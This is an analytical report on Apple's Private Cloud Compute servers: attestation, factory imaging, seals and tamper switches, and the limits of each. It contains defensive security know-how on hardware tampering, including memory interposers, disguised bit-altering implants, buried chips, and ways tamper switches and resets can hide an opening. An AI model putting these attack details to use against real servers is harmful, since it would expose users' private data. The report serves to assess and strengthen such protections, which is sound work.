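# How Apple Says It Builds, Seals and Checks Its Private Cloud Compute Servers

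## What Private Cloud Compute is and what Apple says about its servers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's system for processing Apple Intelligence requests that are too large for a phone or a Mac. Apple Intelligence is the company's name for the generative AI features in its operating systems, such as text summaries and suggested email replies. Apple introduced PCC in June 2024 on servers of its own design and began extending it to Google's data centers in June 2026. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the client software on a Mac and an iPhone. They found that the device automatically selects which requests to send to PCC, without notifying the user or offering a setting to keep every request local. On macOS 15.4, the Mac proofread a text locally but used PCC to summarize an email.

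Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even its own staff, can read the data sent to Private Cloud Compute. It publishes much of the software behind that promise, so researchers can examine it. The servers stay in guarded data centers, so users depend on factory and data center checks of the hardware's condition, which Apple describes and largely carries out itself.

### Why the server has to see the request

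The operator of an end-to-end encrypted service such as iMessage can carry messages without being able to read them, because it doesn't need to compute on their content. A language model, however, has to process the words of a request to answer it. Apple acknowledges in *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post that introduced the system, that a large model in a data center "requires unencrypted access to the user's request" and that full end-to-end encryption is therefore impossible.

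Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it makes the calculation much slower. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open alternative to Apple's system, cites a homomorphic design called THOR that produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes.

Apple moves the end point of the encryption to the servers that process requests. The user's device encrypts the request to the public keys of particular servers, so the load balancers and gateways on the way handle only ciphertext. The chosen server then decrypts the request. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, the server could in principle store everything it processes, and no cryptographic protocol can force it to delete the data. Deletion therefore depends on software. Even if the software deleted the request thoroughly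 afterwards, an attacker who could read the server's memory during processing, or copy its keys, would still have the request.

### The node and its credentials

A PCC node is a server that decrypts and processes user requests. Apple builds it around its own chips and gives it an operating system cut down from iOS and macOS. The company left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging so that administrators cannot log in to the node and inspect it, even to fix an outage. Secure Boot and code signing restrict the node to software that Apple has approved.

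The chip contains the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that creates and protects keys. Each Secure Enclave has a UID, a secret unique to that chip. The node's keys derive from the UID, so another chip of the same model cannot produce them. According to Apple, nobody can duplicate or extract the keys that decrypt requests. The Secure Enclave also generates new random encryption keys for the node's data volume at every reboot and does not keep the old ones, so anything left on the volume becomes unreadable.

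An attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about its identity and the software it is running. It identifies the software by a measurement, a short cryptographic digest that changes if anyone alters the code. A user's device checks this measurement against the transparency log, a public, append-only record of the software releases that PCC nodes may run. Apple cannot remove a release from the log without detection, and it promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out earlier.

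Apple's certificate authority issues and signs the node certificate, which ties a node's keys to a server that has passed Apple's hardware checks.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the software side of the device's decision as a formula:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

Here B is the program on the server, m(B) its measurement and L the transparency log. The device accepts the server if the attestation is valid and the log contains the measurement. With the certificate, Apple's full rule has a third condition:

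accept(n) = ValidCertificate(n) ∧ VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

where n is the node that runs B. Only the certificate carries any information about how Apple built, shipped and inspected the server.

### What attestation cannot show

A valid attestation proves that it came from a genuine chip and that the chip measured a certain piece of software. It does not prove that the chip is in the server Apple built, or that nobody has added anything next to it. If someone attached a probe to the circuit board, the chip could still measure the same software and sign the same attestation.

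Attacks on other manufacturers' products show that the problem is practical. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) examines confidential computing, the processor features that isolate and encrypt a running workload and attest to it, on Intel and AMD chips. It notes that the attestation contains no evidence of where the machine is, and that both manufacturers explicitly exclude active tampering with the memory connection from the attacks they defend against. Researchers have carried out such tampering with equipment costing less than $1,000. One such attack, TEE.fail, uses a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, puts the time needed at three minutes, although the attacker must also have compromised the operating system kernel. These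 attacks worked on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA technology and are not evidence of a flaw in Apple's chips, but they show why a signature from a genuine chip cannot prove what is on the board around it.

The physical checks have to fill this gap, and the certificate conveys their outcome to the user. A phone can verify only that Apple signed the certificate, because it cannot examine a seal or a photograph of a circuit board. In the system description it supplied for Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an auditor's public report on the company's controls, Apple acknowledges that the certificate authority is "only as secure as the inputs" to the issuing process.

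A second gap is in the software, and inspecting the hardware would not close it. Husain and Nguyen built a small model of the PCC checks on ordinary computers and ran two programs through it. One program secretly kept enough data for them to reconstruct a reduced version of each photograph it processed. Both programs passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical images for all 27 test photographs. The experiment did not involve Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not allege that Apple does this. They argue that attestation identifies a program but does not check its behavior, which someone else must examine.

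### The attacker Apple has in mind

Apple's threat model, which describes the attackers the system must withstand, includes one who has physical access to a node and the expertise to "subvert some of the hardware security properties of the system", and who might extract data while the node is processing it. This attacker may attack the server in the supply chain, before it arrives, or enter a data center later. The risk of entry also applies to other companies' buildings, because Apple houses part of the system in shared facilities and relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC for physical security.

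Apple describes two defenses against hardware attacks. The first is a hardened supply chain, meant to make an attack at scale "prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered". The second limits what a small attack can gain, mainly through target diffusion. This is Apple's name for routing requests so that nobody can steer a particular user to a chosen node.

Apple qualifies its claim with the words "at scale" and does not say that its checks will catch every altered server. It introduces target diffusion as protection against smaller and more sophisticated attacks that "might otherwise avoid detection", thereby conceding that some could. A rough calculation shows why altering many servers is harder to hide. Suppose the checks catch any one altered server with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k altered servers all escape detection is then (1 − p)^k. If p is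 10 percent, a single altered server escapes nine times out of ten, but the chance that fifty all escape is about half a percent.

These figures are illustrative, as Apple has published no detection rate. The assumption of independence also favors the defender. If an attacker designs an implant that the checks can't detect, p is zero for every copy and every altered server passes. Scale helps the defender only if the checks can detect that kind of alteration, so what each check covers matters more than the number of checks.

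### The June 2024 passage, claim by claim

Apple first described the physical process in one short paragraph of its June 2024 post. That paragraph contains nine claims that would establish different things if true.

| Claim | Apple's words | Type | Details absent from the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components at manufacturing | "inventory" | Procedure | Which components |
| Imaging of components | "high-resolution imaging" | Procedure | The method, and what Apple compares the images with |
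| Sealing of each server | "sealed" | Procedure | How the seal works |
| Activation of a tamper switch | "activated" | Procedure | What the switch senses, and what follows if it trips |
| Revalidation at the data center | "extensive revalidation" | Procedure, and a condition for entry | Which tests, and what counts as failure |
| Cross-checking by several teams | "data from independent sources" | Procedure | Which teams and which sources |
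| Outside monitoring | "not affiliated with Apple" | Procedure | The observer's name and access |
| Certificate for each node | "keys rooted in the Secure Enclave UID" | Procedure | When Apple would withdraw one |
| Refusal of nodes without a valid certificate | "will not send data" | Promised result | None needed to test the claim |

Apple takes the inventory and the images before it closes the server, while the parts are still visible, so that it has a record from before shipment. Revalidation happens after shipment, and the certificate comes last.

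Nearly all the verbs in Apple's list of steps describe things people do, such as inventory, image, seal, cross-check and monitor. A team can do all of this faithfully and still miss an implant. Apple's statements about results are separate from the list and less precise. One is the claim about cost and discovery. The other is that these processes "broadly protect hardware from compromise", where "broadly" allows for exceptions. Apple gives no figure for either claim.

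Apple used firmer wording in the later description it gave to Ernst & Young. It wrote that the provisioning controls are meant to confirm that each node arrived in the "exact same state it left the manufacturing facility", and that one requirement is to validate that the node is "authentic, untampered Apple silicon". Even one undetected change would mean a node failed to meet the first standard. Read literally, the second phrase covers only the chip, not the rest of the server.

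The last row of the table differs from the others because the refusal happens on the user's own device. Apple has released source code for the component that enforces the device's checks, so outsiders can read the rule. Dittmar and colleagues report that they cannot rebuild the shipped software from the published source, which leaves some doubt about whether the two match. Even so, someone with a Mac and enough patience can investigate this claim, while the other eight concern events in factories and data centers.

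Cross-checking by several teams would hinder a single corrupt employee, or an intruder who had altered one database. It would offer much less protection if Apple itself were dishonest or acting under compulsion. *OpenPcc* raises this objection because the same company operates the service and vouches for its hardware. The paper compares six existing designs and gives Apple's no credit for separating the two roles. Of the nine claims, only the one about an outside observer involves another party, so a good deal depends on who that observer is and what they can see.

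### The public record

The documents that bear on these claims are few, and most come from Apple.

- **June 2024.** Apple publishes *Private Cloud Compute*, with the passage set out above.
- **October 24, 2024.** Apple releases the PCC Security Guide, its main technical reference, on the date given by MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces with it a set of tools that run the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac, some source code, and rewards of up to $1 million for reported flaws. The Guide's contents list, which the tracking site ConductAtlas captured in 2026, includes a page called "Hardware Integrity".
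- **February 4, 2026.** Ernst & Young signs the report for the earliest period Apple lists, July 31, 2024 to July 31, 2025, under the title *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report*.
- **June 8, 2026.** Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces the extension to Google Cloud, on different hardware, and promises an update to the Security Guide later in the year.
- **June 25, 2026.** Ernst & Young signs the report for May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026. It is the latest of the four that Apple listed on July 20, 2026, each covering twelve months and overlapping with the one before.

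## Component inventory and imaging at the factory

Apple makes the first record of a PCC node's hardware before sealing the server. In that record, an inventory lists the parts that belong in the server, and images show what was on the boards when Apple closed the case.

In its system description in the 2026 Ernst & Young report, Apple commits to maintaining "an appropriate chain of custody for the node's hardware over its entire lifecycle", meaning a continuous record of who held the hardware. It also says that provisioning relies on the same "manufacturing integrity, rigor, and oversight" as its consumer devices, but it does not describe that oversight. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured summarizes the Security Guide's "Hardware Integrity" page in a single line about "rigorous security processes".

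The table shows how far the June 2024 post answers the practical questions about these records.

| Question | Status in the post | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| When does Apple make the records? | Stated | At manufacturing, before sealing |
| What does the inventory record? | Not stated | "Components", with no list and no mention of serial numbers |
| Does Apple image every server or a sample? | Implied: every server | Apple refers to "each server" but gives no count |
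| How does Apple make the images? | Not stated | "High-resolution", with no mention of cameras or X-rays |
| Who keeps the images, and for how long? | Not stated | No custodian and no retention period |
| Does Apple compare the images again after delivery? | Not stated | Teams cross-check data, but Apple does not say that the data include images |

The third row could mean that Apple images every server and compares either all of the images or only a few with a reference. Apple would be much more likely to find an altered board if it compared them all.

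### Where Apple builds the servers

When Apple described the imaging in June 2024, it was making its servers abroad. Apple (2025) announced in August that a 250,000-square-foot plant in Houston, Texas, would build servers "previously manufactured outside the U.S." It did not say where they had been made. The plant had produced its first test unit in July, and Apple planned mass production for 2026.

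Production started sooner than that. In October 2025 Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said Houston was already shipping servers for Private Cloud Compute, according to MacRumors' *Apple Starts Shipping Made-in-America AI Servers Early* (2025). In February, Apple (2026) said the plant also produces the servers' logic boards and that the finished machines go to Apple data centers around the country. MacRumors' *Apple Opens Houston Advanced Manufacturing Center Ahead of Mac Mini Production* (2026) reported that the site was still making AI servers in August 2026, when Apple opened a training center there.

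Making the boards and assembling the servers on one site avoids a shipment during which someone could alter a board before Apple images it. The chips and other parts still come from suppliers, and Apple does not name the maker of the servers' processors in its announcements. It does not mention imaging in them either, so it is only a reasonable assumption that Houston follows the procedure Apple described in 2024.

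Apple may have been particularly worried about shipping. Fortune (2016) relayed a report, based on one unnamed source, that Apple had long suspected unknown parties of intercepting servers being shipped to it and adding chips and firmware. Apple declined to comment. A picture taken before shipment directly addresses that kind of attack, provided that someone later compares the server with it.

Unconfirmed photographs suggest how many parts an inventory might have to cover. tbreak describes leaked pictures of what appears to be an Apple server, with 32 processors in one chassis and a diagram that matches numbered board positions to part numbers. Cult of Mac, which cautions "if authentic", counts four columns of eight small boards. If PCC nodes look like this, an inventory has to track each board separately. Replacing a faulty board would also make the chassis differ from its factory image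 without any tampering, so the replacement would need its own record.

### How an inventory or an image can expose a change

An inventory check compares the components recorded at the factory with those found in the machine later. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, describes a version in which the manufacturer stores information about a computer's components inside the machine and the buyer later validates it with software tools. If someone has swapped a storage drive, the new drive's serial number won't match the recorded one. The method depends on parts that identify themselves to software, so it would miss a small implant that taps a wire and doesn't respond to queries.

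An image can reveal such a part because it records everything in view, whether or not the part communicates. The comparison takes four steps:

1. An inspector obtains a reference image of a board known to be genuine, which engineers call a "golden" sample.
2. Software registers the two images: it shifts, rotates and scales the new one until fixed points such as drill holes coincide with those in the reference. Without this step, every edge on the board would look like a change.
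3. A program compares features such as outlines, colors and part markings, and flags the regions that differ.
4. A person examines each flagged region and decides whether it shows a different part, ordinary variation in manufacturing or a trick of the light.

The last step is necessary because a difference between two images may not come from an alteration. *FPIC* (2022), a paper on optical inspection of circuit boards, points out that it can also come from the environment. *ChangeChip* (2021) presents software that automates the comparison and looks for soldering faults and missing or misaligned parts. Its developers built a test set of only 20 image pairs.

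The choice of reference determines which attacks the comparison can catch. If the inspector compares a delivered server with its own factory picture, any part added in transit will stand out, but an implant that a factory worker soldered on before the picture will be in both images and will pass. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, make this point about all methods that rely on an earlier measurement of the same machine. They argue that the defender needs a trusted model of how the board should look in order to catch tampering during manufacture.

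Even a trusted model fails if the attacker has corrupted the design behind it. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged such an attack on motherboards from Supermicro. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) recounts the allegation that agents bribed or threatened plant managers into adding a spy chip to the original board designs. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story, and Harrison and colleagues found that it gave too little technical detail to analyze. The scenario still shows a limit of comparing images, which finds nothing wrong if every board, including the golden sample, carries the same extra part.

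Unlike a company that buys finished servers, Apple designs its own, so it can check the boards against design files that never left its control. To avoid detection, an outside attacker would have to alter those files as well as the boards. The check would be easier to defeat for someone inside Apple with access to both, or for anyone who could replace a stored image with a picture of the altered board. It therefore depends as much on protecting the stored images as on their sharpness.

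### What optical images and X-rays reveal

Apple's phrase "high-resolution imaging" could refer to several techniques, and Mehta and colleagues compare the main ones. An ordinary camera takes seconds per image, magnifies two to ten times and costs at most a few thousand dollars. An optical microscope takes minutes and can magnify up to 2,500 times, but the inspector must stitch many small pictures together to cover a large board, which can leave artifacts and uneven lighting. Both record only the surface. X-rays pass through the board and show its internal wiring, but a scan takes hours. X-ray images also have a single color channel and are not enough on their own to identify a component.

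The next table applies these properties to the alterations an attacker might make.

| Alteration | Optical image | X-ray image |
|---|---|---|
| Part added to the surface | Shows it, unless another part covers it | Shows it |
| Part removed | Shows empty solder pads | Shows the gap |
| Part swapped for one with different markings | Shows the markings | Does not show printed markings |
| Part swapped for a lookalike | May miss it | Can show a different internal structure |
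| Part buried between the board's layers | Misses it | Can show it |
| Changed circuitry inside a chip | Misses it | Misses it at board-level magnification |
| Altered firmware | Misses it | Misses it |
| Malicious part in the approved design | Matches the reference | Matches the reference |

The main reason to X-ray a board is to find parts buried inside it. Bloomberg's story included a claim, which Mehta and colleagues repeat, that investigators had found thin chips embedded in the fiberglass beneath other components. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adds guidance for AI facilities to existing NIST controls, calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with radiography among the techniques. Apple does not say in its post that it X-rays anything. At an assumed two hours per board, X-raying the 32 boards in the leaked photographs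 would occupy a scanner for 64 hours.

Malicious parts are harder to detect in camera images when they match the size and position of the parts they replace. Harrison and colleagues describe a proposal by the security researcher Trammell Hudson to replace a resistor on the data line between a server's management controller and its firmware memory. The substitute would be an active component that changes selected bits as the controller reads them, so the controller would run code that is not in the memory chip. Hudson demonstrated the bit-changing with a programmable chip. A resistor-sized version would be harder to build, partly because it would have to draw its power from the data line, but Hudson argues that sophisticated attackers could solve such problems with known methods.

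Neither method can detect a change inside a chip. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features on a circuit board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip. This difference also makes chips much more expensive to attack, so many designers leave such attacks out of their threat models. Harrison and colleagues consider chip tampering realistic for highly critical systems that face a hostile state, and say that defenders need separate measures against it. Apple's threat model includes very well-resourced attackers, so this gap is relevant to PCC.

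### Why the board is the second line of defense

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that sound security architecture could have prevented most of them. If a chip encrypts everything it sends across the board and verifies everything it reads, an implant on the wires gives an attacker little, even if it goes undetected. Hudson's false resistor would fail against a controller that checks the signature on its firmware. Secure Boot performs this check on a PCC node, so it also matters less that a photograph can't show altered firmware.

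Apple appears to follow the same reasoning. In its system description, Apple names its chip and the related software as the node's trusted computing base, the parts on which the security of the whole depends. The rest of the board is outside it. Harrison and colleagues recommend using cryptography first, then inspection to fill the gaps and insure against mistakes.

Power regulators, analog circuits and simple logic cannot carry out cryptographic protocols, so an attacker can replace or manipulate them without breaking any signature. An attacker might use a modified power circuit to disturb a processor at a chosen moment, or to measure its power consumption and infer a key. Attestation would not reveal the modification. Inspection could, but it cannot detect changes made afterward, so a server then needs other protection.

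### Measured detection rates

Published figures for automated board inspection are lower than the word "high-resolution" might suggest. In *PCB-MC*, Villa, Gibson and Talavera (2026) tested whether software can find where components are missing from a board. They marked 9,435 such places by hand in 615 images of 197 board designs. They then trained the software on some designs and tested it on others, so that it could not simply memorize a layout.

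The best method, in which one program picked out suspicious places and another checked them, missed 75 percent of the absent parts. It also scored low on a combined measure of missed parts and false alarms, which implies that most of its alarms were wrong. The other object detectors missed between 87 and 93 percent. Size made a difference. One of these detectors missed every absent LED and 68 percent of absent chips, which leave a larger and more distinctive set of solder pads. Dividing the images into tiles to preserve detail did not help, so higher resolution alone would probably not solve the problem.

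Four other methods, which learn what normal products look like and flag deviations, found none of the missing parts. Villa and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an aligned reference image for each board. Apple's situation is much easier, because it knows its own designs and can photograph every board from the same angle under the same light. The miss rates are therefore weak evidence of how well Apple's comparison works, but they do show how much any inspection depends on a good reference, and why storing sharp pictures is not enough to detect changes.

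These studies give no comparable figure for the most important case, a deliberate implant on a board for which the inspector has a reference. Harrison and colleagues complain that researchers usually report which test cases their method caught, and that each group chooses different cases. They found few physical measurements of how subtle a realistic attack could be. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) finds a similar gap in newer work. At the assembly stage, the generative AI tools it covers look for manufacturing defects, and security validation "remains unexplored". The distinction matters because defects are accidental, while an attacker can study the inspection and choose a part it tends to overlook.

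### How many boards Apple would have to compare

A short calculation shows what a given detection rate is worth across many servers. Let f be the share of boards that an attacker has altered, s the probability that a comparison catches an altered board, and n the number of boards compared. A comparison of one randomly chosen board then exposes an alteration with probability fs and finds nothing with probability 1 − fs. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one detection is:

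P = 1 − (1 − fs)^n

Suppose an attacker has altered one board in a thousand (f = 0.1 percent) and a comparison catches an altered board nine times out of ten (s = 90 percent). If Apple compares 1,000 boards, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1,000, or about 59 percent. Apple would have to compare about 3,300 boards to raise that chance to 95 percent. Villa and colleagues' best method found 25 percent of missing parts. If s were also 25 percent, 1,000 comparisons would give a 22 percent chance of at least one detection.

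All these values are assumptions, and Apple publishes none of them. The example also leaves out false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine boards, a batch of 1,000 with one altered board produces about ten false alarms. The reviewer must examine every flagged board with the same care, although nearly all the flags will be caused by dust, glare or a harmless change of supplier.

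An attacker who wants to read some requests, no matter whose, may need only one server. Suppose one server among 5,000 is altered, Apple compares 500 chosen at random, and the comparison catches an altered server nine times out of ten. The sample has a 10 percent chance of including the altered server, so the chance of catching it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. If Apple compared all 5,000, the chance would be 90 percent.

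The NIST control behind the SL5 guidance allows an organization to inspect at random, on a schedule, or after a warning sign such as changed packaging. Random sampling can work well against an attacker who alters many boards, since finding one gives the company reason to open the rest. Apple is likely to catch a single altered server only if it compares every image it takes.

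## Sealing the server and the tamper switch

The factory images record a server's condition when Apple took them. They are useful months later in a data center only if Apple can tell whether anyone has opened the case since, which the seal and the tamper switch are meant to show.

Apple covers the seal and the tamper switch in half a sentence of its June 2024 post, saying it takes the inventory and images "before each server is sealed and its tamper switch is activated". This order makes sense because workers must close the case before they can arm a switch that detects an open one, but it leaves an interval between imaging and activation. If someone altered a board during that interval, the images would predate the change and the switch would not register an opening, so only a later internal inspection would reveal it. Apple could keep the interval to minutes by doing all the work at one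 station, but it doesn't say how long the interval lasts.

The wording is loose in other ways. "Sealed" could mean that workers attach a numbered label that tears when someone lifts the lid, or just that they close the lid. "Activated" suggests that the tamper switch is an electrical device. Apple also changes units partway through, imaging the components of "the PCC node" and issuing a certificate for each node, but sealing "each server". If a server contains several nodes, one seal covers all of them, though each has its own certificate.

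| Left open by the June 2024 post | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What the switch senses | A switch under the lid may miss entry from another side |
| Whether it works without mains power | A server has no mains power in transit |
| Where it stores its state | An attacker may be able to rewrite an unprotected record |
| Whether it stays active in service | Someone could open a server after its certification |
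| What a triggered switch causes | A logged alert and an erased key protect users very differently |
| Who may reset it | A reset can remove the evidence of an opening |

The Security Guide's "Hardware Integrity" page is the natural place for such details. The running text of Apple's system description in Ernst & Young's 2026 report mentions neither a seal nor a switch. It lists "ongoing verification" among the processes it covers but doesn't explain the phrase, which could include reading the switch on working servers.

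### How a tamper switch works

Chassis switches are common in servers and office PCs, so the general mechanism is well known. A sensor detects the opening and a latch stores the fact that it happened. Both need a power source, and a trusted reader has to check the latch and act on it. With 1 standing for "open" or "tampered", the latch follows a simple rule:

L(t+1) = (L(t) ∨ S(t)) ∧ ¬R(t)

Here S is the sensor's reading, L is the stored state and R is a reset. If S is 1 even for a moment, L stays at 1 until someone resets it. Without the latch, a thief could open the case and close it again, and the sensor would read the same as before.

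Northern Micro's *Chassis Intrusion* describes a basic PC version, in which a mechanical switch connected to the motherboard triggers an alert if the cover comes off while the system is on. This switch would not detect an opening while a server is being shipped with its power off. The *Intrusion Detection Guide* for developers of OpenBMC, open-source firmware for the controllers that supervise servers, adds a latch with its own coin-cell battery. The latch can record an opening while the server has no other power. OpenBMC's standard components handle only the live switch, so a manufacturer has to build support for the latch.

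A common coin cell could power the circuit for much longer than shipping takes. It holds about 220 milliampere-hours, so if the circuit draws 5 microamperes, it would last 44,000 hours, or about five years.

The sensor can cover more than the lid. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) presents a server design for data centers whose own administrators may be hostile. It suggests a mesh that can detect someone opening the chassis or destroying a protective layer.

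### Evidence, response and resistance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes between types of tamper protection. Tamper evidence allows someone to discover a physical manipulation afterwards. Tamper response means that the manipulation triggers an automatic action, which can range from deleting secrets (zeroization) to permanently destroying the chip. Tamper resistance makes the hardware difficult to open, for example with locks or a hard enclosure.

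Apple's sentence could describe either tamper evidence or tamper response, and which one a server needs depends on whether it is in transit or in service. In transit, it has no certificate and no user data, so there is little to erase. Evidence is enough at that stage if someone reads the latch before Apple certifies the server and Apple rejects any server whose switch has tripped. Once in service, the server has keys that decrypt requests. To protect users, the switch would then have to stop the server at once, because an attacker could copy requests overnight before staff read an alert the next morning.

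Parts of Apple's design would suit such a response. Restarting the Secure Enclave already makes the data volume unreadable, so a switch that forced a restart would erase its contents. The node's identity is harder to destroy, because its keys derive from the UID inside the chip and not from a secret in battery-powered memory. Apple could instead withdraw the certificate or disable the chip. The patent text *Chassis security switch* describes a related approach for another machine, in which the processor turns off a secure element (a chip that protects secrets) if someone separates the chassis from the area that houses it. Apple does not say in its post that its own switch triggers any of this.

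Staff have to notice a tripped switch soon enough to investigate it. Apple expects the companies that run its shared facilities to keep camera images of the entrances to server areas for 90 days, according to the system description in Ernst & Young's report. If staff discovered the tripped switch four months after someone opened the server, the footage of that person might be gone.

Seals and inspections go some way toward detecting tampering, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes, but there is a limit to how thorough inspections can be. It would rather have hardware that prevents tampering, so that the operator doesn't have to trust everyone with physical access. It also proposes research into a response that needs no battery:

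1. The device measures physical properties of its own enclosure.
2. It derives a key from the measurements and encrypts its secrets with that key.
3. When it needs the secrets, it measures the enclosure again and derives the key anew.
4. If someone has cut or opened the enclosure, the measurements differ, the key is wrong and the secrets stay encrypted.

This would suit a server in transit. A running server already has its secrets in usable form, so it would have to keep measuring and shut down when the result changed.

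### FIPS 140-3 as a yardstick

FIPS 140-3 is the U.S. government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. Its four levels of physical security provide a rough scale for the physical protections Apple describes, though Apple does not claim in its post that a PCC server meets any of them.

| Level | Main physical requirement | What a server would need by analogy |
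|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Ordinary sound construction |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings, or pick-resistant locks | A seal that shows damage |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover | A switch that erases keys |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Sensors on every side, not only at the lid |

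A seal that shows damage would put the server near Level 2. The switch would move the server toward Level 3 only if tripping the switch erased secrets, and nothing in Apple's sentence suggests Level 4. The comparison also depends on which hardware is certified, because a manufacturer may submit a single chip, a card or a whole chassis, and a high level for the chip would be little evidence of how well the board around it is protected.

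Level 3 also requires that nobody can probe through the ventilation openings without leaving a trace, which is difficult in a machine that has to blow air across dozens of hot chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* says this problem is unsolved for AI hardware generally, because both the cooling and the fast connections between chips have to pass through the enclosure wall. It calls for more research before anyone relies heavily on anti-tamper measures for such machines.

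### How a switch can fail

A switch under the lid detects the lid's position. If someone reaches the inside without moving the lid, S stays at 0 and the latch does not record the entry.

The latch can also trip when nobody has opened the case, because of a badly seated lid, a weak battery or vibration, such as during transport by road or air. If false alarms happen often, staff get used to clearing them without much thought. If the switch erases keys, each false alarm may also take a good server out of use. Designers are therefore tempted to make the sensor less sensitive, which makes it easier for an attacker to open the case without tripping it.

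A simple switch cannot sign its reading, so the circuit that reads it cannot verify cryptographically that the electrical level came from the real switch. Faulty or altered software could also misreport the switch's state, and even a correct alarm has no effect if the people who issue certificates never check it. The reading would probably be harder to falsify if it went directly to the Secure Enclave rather than through a general management controller, but Apple does not say which arrangement it uses.

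Detecting an opening requires the sensor, the latch with its power supply, the reader and the staff all to perform correctly. If each does so 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, together they detect 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of openings. These figures are only illustrative, and a capable attacker would target the weakest part.

The reset may be the most delicate part of the design. Technicians need it when they repair a machine, but whoever controls it can hide that the machine was opened. *Chassis security switch* describes a processor that resets the switch after authenticating the user, so an authorized insider could still conceal an opening. A design could require two people for each reset, or keep a count of openings that nobody can lower. Apple requires staff from three teams to take part when it issues certificates, but the post does not say whether a reset has the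 same requirement or leaves a permanent record.

### The photographs of August 2026

An X user, @hsuchingpo, posted the leaked server photographs in late August 2026 with the caption "Apple M5 Server". Charlton (2026), in *Leaked Images Give First Look at Apple's AI Servers*, notes that the account has leaked Apple hardware and prototypes before, and that the leaker said only that the machine was "most likely" part of Private Cloud Compute.

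The pictures show a flat, rack-mounted chassis with its lid off. According to iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026), it has room for up to 32 removable compute boards, which slide into a shared connecting board (the backplane) and lock in place with blue and red latches. Notebookcheck's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers may be powered by Apple M5* (2026) instead describes two rows of eight. It also notes that a service diagram inside the lid lists only 14 numbered positions, which matches neither count. The leaker added that the server needs a separate Mac Studio desktop computer for "software control", and that nobody outside Apple can activate it.

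One close-up shows an Apple logo on a chip, which suggests the pictures are authentic. The other evidence is weaker than it appears. tbreak reports that AppleInsider and Notebookcheck both matched the pictures to Apple's promotional shots of its Houston factory, but Notebookcheck's article makes no such comparison and warns that the machine may be an engineering or preproduction build.

Even a genuine M5 server might not be the kind Apple had in mind in June 2024. 9to5Mac reports that PCC servers have historically used the M2 Ultra, an older and larger chip. Apple may seal the newer machine differently.

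Notebookcheck, iClarified and Cult of Mac do not mention a seal or a tamper switch in their descriptions. That is weak evidence of absence, because a sensor can be tiny or out of view, and a prototype may never have had one. The open lid doesn't show that anyone defeated a seal, because Apple may never have sealed this machine, or its switch may have tripped as intended. A photograph cannot show whether a circuit had power, what its latch had stored or what the firmware did when the lid came off.

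### What removable boards would mean for the seal

If the servers in Apple's data centers have this layout, a single switch under the lid could guard all the boards, since the latches are inside the case. The switch would record that someone had opened the server but not which board they had touched. After an unexplained opening, Apple would have to treat all 32 boards as suspect.

A seal on each board would narrow the search, but it would not cover the backplane that connects the boards. Board-level sensors would also need power when the server is off. *Power Circuitry for Security Circuitry* (Norton, 2019), a patent application for modular servers in general, describes an auxiliary source that powers the security circuits inside the separate modules. A board would still lose this power when removed, unless it had its own battery.

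Cryptography alone protects against a substitute compute board, because the new board has a different UID and cannot use the old board's certificate. But an attacker who removed a board, altered it and put it back would keep the genuine chip and its keys. The seal matters most against that attacker, and against one who changes the backplane or a fan module, which may have no cryptographic identity. If the alleged Mac Studio reads the switches or controls the boards, sealing only the server leaves an important machine, and the cable to it, outside the seal.

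Repairs would complicate any of these arrangements. Notebookcheck infers from the latches that technicians can swap boards while the server runs. That would be hard to do with a switch that shuts everything down when the lid opens, unless Apple can suspend the switch for maintenance. But an insider could also misuse a way to suspend it.

If, say, 2 percent of boards failed each year, independently of one another, a chassis with 32 boards would have about a 48 percent chance (1 − 0.98³²) of at least one failure in a year. If technicians replaced every failed board on site, they would open nearly half of all servers each year, so an opened case would not be suspicious by itself. Someone would have to match each opening to a repair order, check the new board and arm the switch again.

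Apple could also leave failed boards in place and keep the case shut. At the same failure rate, a server would lose about 6 percent of its capacity over three years, which may be acceptable if it keeps the factory seal intact. Apple does not say in its post whether it repairs sealed servers in the data center, sends them back or runs them unrepaired until it retires them.

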